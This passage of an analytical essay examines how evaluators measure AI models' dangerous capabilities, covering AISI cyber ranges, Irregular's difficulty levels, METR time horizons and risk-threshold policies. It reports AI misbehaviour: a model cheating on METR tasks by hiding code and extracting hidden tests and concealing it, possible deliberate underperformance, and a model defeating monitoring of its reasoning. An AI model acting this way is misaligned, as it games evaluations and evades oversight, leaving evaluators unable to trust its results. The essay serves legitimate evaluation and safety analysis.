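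For an attacker who needs one success in five attempts, raising the success rate per attempt from 30% to 60% raises the overall chance from 83% to 99%. For an attacker who needs all five to succeed, the same improvement multiplies the chance by 32, but the attacker would still fail more than nine times in ten. If defenders noticed half of all failed attempts and then shut the attacker out, the 30% model would have at most a 46% chance of succeeding before detection, by the earlier formula, however many attempts the attacker planned.

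The 83% assumes that the true success rate per attempt is exactly 30%. The pass@k estimator used earlier gives 92% for five attempts, using the same ten runs with three successes. Both calculations are valid, and the gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty about the true rate, which could put the chance of success within five attempts anywhere from 30% to more than 99%.

All of these figures apply to one simulated network. As with other tasks, new ranges would be more informative than more runs on the same one. AISI later ran seven models on an existing range and a new one, for a total of 122 runs. That is about nine runs per model on each range, so the intervals for individual models would still be wide.

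### The industrial-control range

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI found that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before its ability to handle the industrial part was tested. The failure was therefore poor evidence that models are bad at attacking industrial systems.

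The later checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Its true success rate could again be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Models took longer to complete Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, than the 32-step range, so evaluators can't use step counts to compare the difficulty of ranges.

Like the company network, Cooling Tower has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The three complete runs show that a model can find a route to the end, but they are much weaker evidence that it could follow that route in a real plant, where an operator might notice the first wrong command.

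### AISI's cyber horizon

Two ranges are too few to plot success against difficulty, so AISI uses its larger collection of narrow cyber tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a weakness in a website. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates an 80% time horizon, much as METR does for software tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

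AISI has raised its estimate of how quickly this horizon grows. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, enough to make the horizon 2.8 times longer in a year. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, enough to make it almost six times longer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI considers it unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of faster growth.

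Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a study by the research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, but at a 50% success rate.

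The current length of the horizon is much less certain. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Because the models almost never failed the longest tasks, AISI can't tell how quickly their success rates would decline on even longer ones.

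The token limit keeps the horizon measurable but also makes it too short. In the May post, AISI said that without the limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. AISI later used a different fitting method and a limit of 50 million tokens, and estimated that the leading models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Since 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite described in May, the higher figure probably relies on extrapolation.

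The token limit also affects the trend. For models released over the past year, growth was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, and longer tasks require more of them, so a low limit understates progress most for the strongest models. Judging danger from a cyber horizon therefore requires an estimate of how many tokens a real attacker could afford. At the prices AISI reports, an individual could afford 50 million.

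### Irregular's capability levels

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes another way to reduce many results to one number. The evaluator sorts tasks into levels of difficulty, has the model attempt each task several times, and calculates the success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a threshold chosen in advance, such as 10%.

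Irregular bases difficulty on the skill a person would need, rather than the time. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scale from 0 to 10 for multi-step attacks. A newcomer to security research could handle tasks scored below 4, while those scored 9 or more usually require the best researchers. Evaluators first score each step for five skills, including finding vulnerabilities and staying hidden, and then combine the scores:

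$$\text{step score} = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the score for each skill and n is the number of skills. Because of the exponentials, the hardest skill largely determines the result. A step that scores 3.0 for developing an attack and 1.9 for staying hidden gets 3.2 overall. The same formula combines the steps into a score for the whole attack, and the need to plan and coordinate the steps can raise that score by up to two points.

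This score measures skill and can't be converted directly into a chance of success. Ten steps that each score 3.0 combine to 5.3 before any points for planning, which moves the attack from "easy" to "medium". If a model had a 70% chance of succeeding at each step and could not retry, its chance of completing all ten would be 3%. Staying hidden adds 0.2 points in Irregular's example, although being noticed at that step could end the whole attack.

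Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how much results depend on the threshold. Irregular tested two OpenAI models on 226 challenges, grouped by predicted difficulty, that involve real, current software and hardware. OpenAI places the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level of its own cyber scale.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
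| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 10%, both models would be rated "hard", even though Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol only 34. With a threshold of 80%, neither would reach "easy". Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so with a threshold of 35% it would pass "easy", fail "medium" and pass "hard". Irregular's method relies on success generally falling as difficulty rises. These results show that difficulty predicted in advance may not match how difficult the challenges are for a model.

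AISI's horizon and Irregular's levels therefore measure different things, mainly because their thresholds differ. On a logistic curve with a β of 1, a model's 10% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 10% of the time) is 36 times its 80% horizon. If that curve applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 16 minutes and its 10% horizon would be almost 10 hours.

A 10% threshold suits attacks that someone can easily repeat. An 80% threshold is closer to what an attacker with one chance would need, but AISI's 80% threshold still allows the agent to make and correct any number of mistakes within an attempt. How difficult a task looks also depends on whether difficulty is measured by time or by skill, since a task that takes a specialist ten minutes may be impossible for a novice. If evaluators published the success rate at every difficulty level, along with the token limit,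 readers could apply the threshold that fits the attack they are worried about.

### Defenders and the cost of being noticed

The most important omission from AISI's ranges is active defenders and defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would trigger a security alert. CAISI adds that "The Last Ones" contains an intentional path to the goal, which a real network may not. The model also starts with access to the network, so the result doesn't account for the chance that it would fail to get in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

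Even a small chance of being noticed at each step could greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose a model completes 60% of its runs and has a 1% chance of triggering an alert at each of the 32 steps. If one alert ends the attack and alerts are independent of other failures, the model would succeed in about 43% of runs. With a 5% chance per step, it would succeed in about 12%. An agent may take many actions to complete one step, so the chance per step could be higher than either figure. Evaluators could estimate this chance by adding monitoring to an existing range and recording when the first alert occurs, without stopping the run.

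RAND also recommends testing models against active defenders, and AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes tests that already use simulated networks with monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular acknowledges that simulations can't fully reproduce real defences, and that its measurements of how errors build up over long attacks are still coarse.

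Irregular's separate tests of evasion, the ability to avoid detection, come closer to measuring precision. Astra scored 52% on these tests and Sol scored 51%, although Astra improved from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Astra also failed to break into any fully hardened target. These results suggest that evasion has improved less than other cyber skills, but the three groups of tests contain only 22 tasks in total, so a few different evasion tasks might have changed this conclusion.

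Many real targets are not well defended, however. When AISI had agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity as a security event. AISI also had a more advanced monitoring system, which many organisations lack. If a target relied on the basic system alone, an attacker might retry almost as freely as an agent in a simulated range.

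## What can make a measured success rate misleading

A success rate can overstate how dangerous a model is if the simulated network has no defenders, and understate it if the token budget is small. Both errors can affect the same success rate, and they don't reliably cancel out. Neither is visible in the success rate alone, so an evaluator has to look for signs of each in the runs.

### Weak tools and small budgets

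Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that an evaluator uses to bring out a system's best performance. With poor elicitation, a system fails tasks that it could have done. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-sweep varied with the harness, the software through which a model runs commands and sees the results. The model scored 12.8% with mini-SWE and 39.0% with Google's own Antigravity. Google has a reason to highlight a comparison that favors its product, but the gap is large.

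The better harness raised the odds of success from 0.15 to 0.64, a factor of 4.4. On a logistic success curve with a β of 0.8, cutting every task to a sixth of its length would have the same effect. If that curve applied here, an evaluator who had only mini-SWE would have underestimated the time horizon by a factor of six.

Failed runs often contain signs of poor elicitation. The model may misuse a tool, give its answer in the wrong format, or stop with most of its budget unused. If a determined user could fix the cause in an afternoon, the failure is weak evidence of safety. In Andrikopoulos's small trial, for example, adding one rule raised the number of successes from zero out of five to five out of five.

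When the budget is too small, runs end while the agent is still making progress, and the success rate keeps rising as the evaluator raises the budget. The rise can be abrupt. For example, no model completed AISI's 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If success has not levelled off at the largest budget tested, an actor with a larger budget should expect to succeed more often than the measured rate.

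### Refusals and safety filters

A model may refuse a dangerous task, or a safety classifier may block it, and an evaluator who counts these runs as failures will underestimate what the model can do. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) describe this problem in *GDPx*, a benchmark of difficult work in 11 fields, from chip design to law, on which the best model scored 12%. Classifiers lowered the overall scores of some models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the paper also includes a ranking without cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, the three fields in which classifiers sometimes intervene. It calls the affected scores "sandbagged", which usually means that a model underperformed deliberately, but here means only that classifiers lowered the scores.

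In the excluded fields, the benchmark partly compares the models' classifiers. Kan and colleagues rate Muse Wonder Full as clearly the best cyber model available and suggest that Gemini 4 Carbon leads in biology because its classifiers are weaker. Those results are useful to a customer choosing a product, but they would mislead an evaluator who wanted to know what Astra could do for someone who had got around its classifiers.

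Classifiers also distort measured success rates more on long tasks than on short ones. If a classifier has an independent 5% chance of stopping the model at each step, a model that never makes a mistake would finish a two-step task 90% of the time and a 20-step task only 36% of the time. On a success curve, this would look like the model becoming less reliable as tasks get longer.

An evaluator can detect blocked runs by recording why each run ended. Dropping those runs is only a partial solution. If a classifier blocks the hardest tasks most often, the remaining runs will make the model look too strong. Testing a version of the model without the restrictions is better. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version it calls "railfree".

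### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also fail on purpose, for example if its training had given it a goal that a high score would obstruct. Tests of precision are especially vulnerable to this. To do badly on a multiple-choice exam, a model has to give many wrong answers, and it may score below what guessing would produce. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get 12 or fewer right only about once in a thousand tries. A score that low suggests that the model knew which answers to avoid, unless the questions were misleading. But a model can fail a 20-step procedure under all-or-nothing scoring by getting just one step wrong, which looks like an honest mistake.

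An evaluator who suspects that a model is failing a step deliberately can test that step on its own. Suppose the model gets a calculation right in 50 out of 50 separate trials but wrong in 8 out of 10 full procedures. Deliberate failure could explain the gap, but so could the long record of earlier work, since Sinha and colleagues found that some models became less accurate as a task went on. The evaluator could then put the same calculation in a harmless procedure of the same length. If the errors disappeared, deliberate failure would become more likely, though a refusal to help could produce the same pattern.

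Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its leading models, covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In a review also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi concludes that the model is much more aware of being tested, but that the effect on its results is unclear, with evidence in both directions. Awareness alone doesn't establish underperformance, because a model that recognises a test might still do its best.

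Zvi adds that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This drop in performance gives some protection against a model that secretly carries out a difficult plan, but almost none against one that fails deliberately, since it is trying to perform worse.

### Leaked answers and targeted training

A success rate is too high if the model saw the answers during training. The usual sign is that success drops on new tasks of the same difficulty, or on old tasks after the evaluator changes the names and numbers.

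A developer can also raise a score without leaked answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that public descriptions exist for the tasks behind much of METR's chart, and that only 14 of the tasks fall in one important range of lengths, around one and a half to three and a half hours. A developer could generate or buy similar tasks and train on them. Most tasks of this length are hacking exercises or machine-learning work, which AI companies have good reasons to train for anyway.

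With only 14 tasks in this length range, a little training could have a large effect on the success rate. If a model solved 7 of them and extra training let it solve four more, its success rate would rise from 50% to 79%. The model would have improved at those four tasks, but perhaps not at others of the same length. Keeping tasks private prevents leaks, but it doesn't stop a developer from training on close imitations, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a score comes from such training.

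### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software.

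METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The same runs can produce very different success rates depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It cheats in four runs, and of the other six, it succeeds in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR's suite has few tasks at its upper end, so shifts of this size there can move the fitted curve a long way.

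The 11.3-hour figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But it may be too low, because the model might have been able to complete some tasks without the shortcuts it took. The 270-hour figure credits the model with work it didn't do, and it is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the runs with shortcuts avoids both problems but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The middle estimate is therefore very uncertain, with an interval that extends beyond five years of full-time work.

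METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research.

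That conclusion is reasonable, but it makes the assessment depend more on the developer. OpenAI supplied the other scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The estimates also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. The model tried to hide its cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI reported incidents of its own. METR might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in the instructions might have changed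 the estimated horizon.

Occasional cheating can make high reliability impossible to measure. If a model cheats in 5% of runs and those runs count as failures, its measured success rate can't exceed 95%. As with broken tasks, the evaluator would find no task length at which the model reached 99%, even if it succeeded in every run where it didn't cheat.

Whether cheating should count as success depends on the harm being measured. A model that copies an answer from a test file hasn't shown that it can keep cells alive, so an evaluator concerned with laboratory work should not count this as success. But a computer attack can depend on finding a route that the designers did not intend, so the same run can be both a failed programming task and some evidence of hacking ability. To learn whether the model could have done the original task, the evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again.

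### What companies' own work shows

An agent that succeeds on a test without cheating may still fail at ordinary work, where requests are often vague and nobody has prepared a grader. Companies can check this by recording how often agents complete real jobs, but these records have their own problems.

For its September post on research acceleration, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Suppose 100 tasks include 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain cases. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Classifier mistakes matter more when the agent is highly reliable. If the classifier misjudged 5% of successes and 5% of failures, an agent that succeeded 99% of the time would appear to succeed only 94% of the time.

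The September figures also counted successes achieved with human help. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November figures cover only unaided success. They are the better guide to what a novice could achieve with an agent, because a novice may not know when to intervene.

Unaided success roughly doubled or more between March and October, but better models may not explain all of the increase. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. If a workload consisted only of monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code to serve models (25% success), increasing the share of monitoring from 30% to 60% would raise average success from 41% to 57%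 with no change in the model.

In real work, people also find some errors only after they have recorded a success. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It revised 14 other manuscripts the same day. A count of successes on the day of release would have been too high.

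### Naam's estimates and other explanations

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based horizons are far longer, at about 9 hours and 6 hours if Naam's multiples of 33 and 41 are right. The Google estimate uses data from only one period, so it can't show a trend.

Adjusting a success rate for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools can, in principle, matter a great deal. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.8, its 94% horizon would be almost six times shorter than its true 80% horizon. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could reach only 80%. Naam adjusts the OpenAI estimate upward for these problems, but says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions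 much.

Unclear requests can also make a success rate misleading. METR writes its tasks so that a person new to the project can do them, but a researcher may leave out background that a colleague would know. An agent that misunderstands such a request has failed at the job, but that may be weak evidence of how accurately it could follow a complete procedure. Naam sees the clarity of benchmark tasks as a bias in their favour, because evaluators choose work that a machine can grade.

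Another part of the gap exists because researchers who know a project work faster than the people METR times. If they were ten times faster, which Naam treats as the maximum, the gaps would shrink from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold.

The rest could come from the benchmark side of the comparison, which METR did not measure directly. Naam derives it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. A threefold gap is less than two doublings, so an error equivalent to about eight points would remove it. A large part of Naam's 33-fold figure depends on conversions between scales, though this doesn't show that he is wrong.

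Naam's stronger argument is that the gap is growing. He finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. Expert speed can't easily explain this, and neither can a constant share of impossible requests if β stayed the same. A growing share of impossible requests could explain it, and OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. But it may also be that real work contains short jobs on which agents have improved slowly.

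Evidence that AI speeds up research does not settle the dispute. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Rundown AI, METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although this was not a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. But Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research overall.

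Agents could greatly speed up research even if they often fail. A researcher can start ten experiments, discard seven failures and still save time. Someone carrying out a delicate procedure with only one sample can't discard failures, so faster research is weak evidence that agents are ready for that kind of work.

### From software to other kinds of work

Naam's comparison covers only AI research and software, and the differences between fields can be larger. METR found fairly similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. If that gap applied to a model with a 16-hour software horizon, its horizon for visual computer use would be 10 to 24 minutes.

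That calculation is illustrative, because the ratio may have changed since METR measured it. If a model plans a task well but misreads the screen, better vision or a tool that presents the screen's contents as text could suddenly lengthen its horizon. An evaluator should therefore find out why a model fails in a new field before treating its low score as lasting reassurance.

*Where's my ten minute AGI* also points out that many everyday jobs that take people less than an hour remain unautomated, even though models have longer time horizons than that in software. A horizon measured in one field is therefore a poor basis for predicting success in another, such as office or laboratory work.

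### Ability or performance under one set of conditions

A success rate measures a model together with its tools, budget, instructions, restrictions and grading rules, not the model alone. Gemini 4 Neon's scores of 12.8% and 39.0% can both be correct because they come from different harnesses.

An evaluator could define a model's ability as the highest success rate anyone could get from it with realistic resources. Genuine successes then put a lower limit on ability, but failures under one set of conditions don't put an upper limit on it. This definition is useful for asking whether a model could ever do a harmful task, but less so for harms that depend on precision, where the important question is how reliably a particular person could succeed in the attempts they have.

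Suppose a model completes a harmless laboratory procedure 80% of the time when an expert prompts it and 30% of the time when a novice does. The 80% rate is the better guide to what a skilled group could achieve, and the 30% rate to what an unaided novice could. The average of the two, 55%, would be misleading for both.

A measured success rate can become outdated if conditions change after the test. If novices succeeded 30% of the time, that rate could rise without any change to the model, because novices may obtain better software or learn from published prompts. An evaluator can check for this by giving another group of novices the experts' prompts and tools. If this group succeeded 70% of the time, most of the gap between novices and experts would come from knowledge that is easy to pass on. If its rate stayed near 30%, the experts' advantage would more likely lie in noticing and correcting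 errors during the work.

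## Using the measurements in a risk decision

Whether a company should release a model, restrict it or hold it back depends on a fair measurement of the model's success rate, but also on who would attempt the harm, how many such people there are, how often they could try, and how much damage a success would do.

### One success rate in three scenarios

Take a model that completes 3 of 10 runs of a proxy task, a success rate of 30%. In the first scenario, the actor can make ten attempts and nobody notices the failures. In the second, the actor can keep trying, but defenders detect half of all failures and detection ends the effort. In the third, the proxy represents one stage of a plan with five equally hard stages, and the actor gets one attempt at each. The formulas for repeated attempts, detection and chains of steps give

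$$1-0.7^{10} \approx 97\%, \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times 0.5} \approx 46\%, \qquad 0.3^5 \approx 0.2\%$$

The evaluator should name the scenario before seeing the score. Otherwise people can pick the figure that supports the view they already hold, 0.2% if they favour a release or 97% if they oppose it.

A success rate measured over ten runs is very uncertain, and that uncertainty has to be carried through the same formulas as the rate itself. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and 21% to 40% for 30 in 100.

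| Scenario | Best estimate | Range after 3 of 10 | Range after 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten undetected attempts | 97% | 50% to more than 99.9% | 91% to 99.4% |
| Retries, half of failures detected | 46% | 13% to 79% | 35% to 57% |
| Five stages in a row | 0.2% | 0.0001% to 12% | 0.04% to 1% |

More testing would hardly matter in the first scenario, because an actor with even odds of success is already a serious problem. It matters a great deal in the third, where the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from near zero to one in eight, and another 90 runs would narrow this to 1% at most.

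The last row assumes the same uncertain rate for all five stages. If the evaluator tested the stages separately, some of the chance errors would cancel and the range would be narrower. None of these ranges accounts for poor elicitation, cheating or a proxy that is easier than the real act.

### From one actor to expected harm

If N actors try independently and each succeeds with probability P, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-P)^N$. For 100 actors who each have a 0.24% chance of completing the five-stage plan, that chance is about 22%. A success rate that looks negligible for one person may therefore be unacceptable for a model with millions of users if enough of them would try.

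To find the harm that the model adds, an evaluator subtracts what would have happened without it:

$$\text{expected added harm} = (N_1P_1 - N_0P_0)\,H$$

Here $H$ is the damage from one success, $N_1$ and $P_1$ are the number of actors and their chance of success with the model, and $N_0$ and $P_0$ are the same quantities without it. In an invented example, 50 people would try the five-stage plan without the model and 100 would try with it, and the model raises the chance of success at each stage from 20% to 30%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.016 to 0.243. The model therefore adds about $2.3 billion of expected harm if a success causes $10 billion of damage, and about $230,000 if it causes $1 million.

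Most of that increase comes from better performance at each stage, which makes an actor 7.6 times as likely to finish. The number of actors only doubles, but it is usually the hardest input to estimate, because testing a model can't measure how many people want to cause a particular harm.

The actors are also less independent than the formula assumes, because they would all use the same model. If a new version raised the success rate at one stage from 30% to 90%, every actor's chance of finishing would triple on the day of release.

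### Models that turn benchmark scores into risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is the most detailed published attempt at such a calculation. It models nine kinds of attack. Each model divides the attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. The models treat each step as pass or fail, which leaves out partial success.

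The inputs are scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts estimated what a given score would imply for the factors in the risk models through a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. Language models simulating experts gave further estimates. The researchers then combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from the estimated ranges. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and brought more targets within reach, although the main cause of the increase in risk differed between kinds of attack.

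This is clearly better than a general statement that a model is worrying, because a critic can dispute each number separately. The weak point is the link from a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success, which has to be estimated by judgement because nobody has observed enough real attacks at each score to check it. Using language models to simulate experts may not add much, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

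Multiplying uncertain factors makes the result more uncertain than any single factor. If each of four factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by about nine times if the errors are independent, and by 81 times if they all point the same way. A risk model that multiplies such factors is more useful for finding which factor matters most than for deciding whether the risk is above or below an exact limit.

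Anthropic mostly argues in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that its models pursue harmful goals of their own. The report breaks the assessment into claims, such as that a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that a safeguard is "somewhat likely" to contain it. These claims are structured like a quantitative model, but readers can't combine them without guessing the numbers. If "unlikely" means 5% for one claim and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 60% for the next, the remaining risk is 2%. If they mean 20% and 55%, it is 9%.

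### Ruling a danger in or out

An evaluator can conclude that a danger exists only if the lower confidence bound on the success rate is above the level that would be dangerous, and can rule the danger out only if the upper bound is below that level. If the level lies between the two bounds, the test is inconclusive.

If decision-makers will accept at most a 10% chance that a given actor eventually succeeds, the model's highest acceptable success rate differs greatly across the three scenarios. The last column shows how many tests in a row the model would have to fail before an evaluator could be 95% confident that its success rate is below that scenario's limit.

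| Scenario | Highest acceptable success rate | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten undetected attempts | 1.0% per attempt | 285 |
| Retries, half of failures detected | 5.3% per attempt | 56 |
| Five stages in a row | 63% per stage | 4 |

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% confidence bounds are 9% and 61%. (Each bound allows a 5% chance of error on one side only, so they are slightly closer together than the ends of the 95% interval.) The lower bound is above the limit in the first two scenarios, so the result rules the danger in. In the third, the upper bound is just below the limit of 63%, so the same ten runs rule the danger out, though they would not have with a fourth success.

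A danger that depends on precision is therefore easier to rule out, provided every stage has to succeed and nobody can retry. If either condition fails, the limit of 63% is far too high.

A confidence bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can put a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, because no principled method can show that an evaluator has brought out the model's best performance. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. Thousands of runs with the first setup would have produced a very narrow interval around 5%, far below what an attacker with the better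 setup could achieve.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception, in principle, for misuse. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at finding and using a model's dangerous abilities, their failure to cause the harm is evidence that the attacker would fail too. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose most of these if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download. Barnett and Thiergart expect it to be easier for evaluators to outperform amateurs than to outperform well-funded states.

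Evaluators can directly test a claim such as "a novice with $10,000 and one sample will fail at least 90% of the time", and update it when better tools appear. The broader claim that evaluations can't set upper limits is right about a model's full potential, but too strong as an objection to a specific claim like this one.

In their policies, some companies try to allow for this uncertainty with a safety buffer, acting on signs of a weaker ability before the dangerous one appears. Barnett and Thiergart note that Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's first policy discussed such a buffer openly, while OpenAI's relied on it implicitly. The two authors object that the weaker ability and the dangerous one could appear together. This is more likely for tasks that depend on precision, because the share of completed plans can stay near zero and then jump. For example, when the chance of success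 at each of five stages rises from 30% to 90%, the chance of completing all five rises from 0.2% to 59%.

### Thresholds written in words

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The system card for Claude Opus 5 defines CB-1 as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

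Neither definition contains a success rate, and neither does OpenAI's "High" threshold, which depends on whether a capability would "significantly increase" existing risks. A model that raised novices' success rate from 1% to 4% would quadruple their chances, but 96% of them would still fail. Raising the rate from 40% to 60% would multiply their chances by only 1.5, though 20 more people in every hundred would succeed. Reasonable people could disagree about which of these is significant help.

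CB-2 requires more precision than CB-1 because a team with the model must be able to complete the whole project, including testing and deployment. Given the definition, a natural standard is how often a comparable team succeeds with a real specialist. If teams with a specialist completed a harmless proxy project 60% of the time and teams with the model did so 55% of the time, the model would be close to a functional substitute, but it would not be if teams with the model succeeded only 10% of the time. Anthropic's definition doesn't include a threshold for how close the two rates must be.

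The wording of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Although Anthropic called the change a clarification, the new version is harder to reach on a plain reading, because a model could give such a team a lot of help without replacing a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic uses numbers within individual tests, such as its level of 1.8 critical failures per protocol, to decide when to look more closely, but it doesn't base the classification on them alone. *Section 2*, an unofficial set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that since February 2026 the policy has generally put less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

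A single required success rate for every scenario would be far too high for an attack that someone can repeat and far too low for a plan with many stages. An overall assessment avoids this problem but gives a company more room to reach the answer it wants. A policy could avoid both problems by stating a success rate for each scenario, along with the assumed actor and number of attempts.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for AI research, does have a number, but deciding whether it has been met can still take a lot of judgement. Anthropic would reach it if AI doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the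 next day Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

According to Playtech's Romanian news article *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the policy covers an acceleration that staff expect as well as one they observe, so the two statements are compatible. Counting forecasts makes sense when a measurement would arrive too late, but it also means that outsiders can't check the decision by repeating a test.

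### Astra and Opus 5.5

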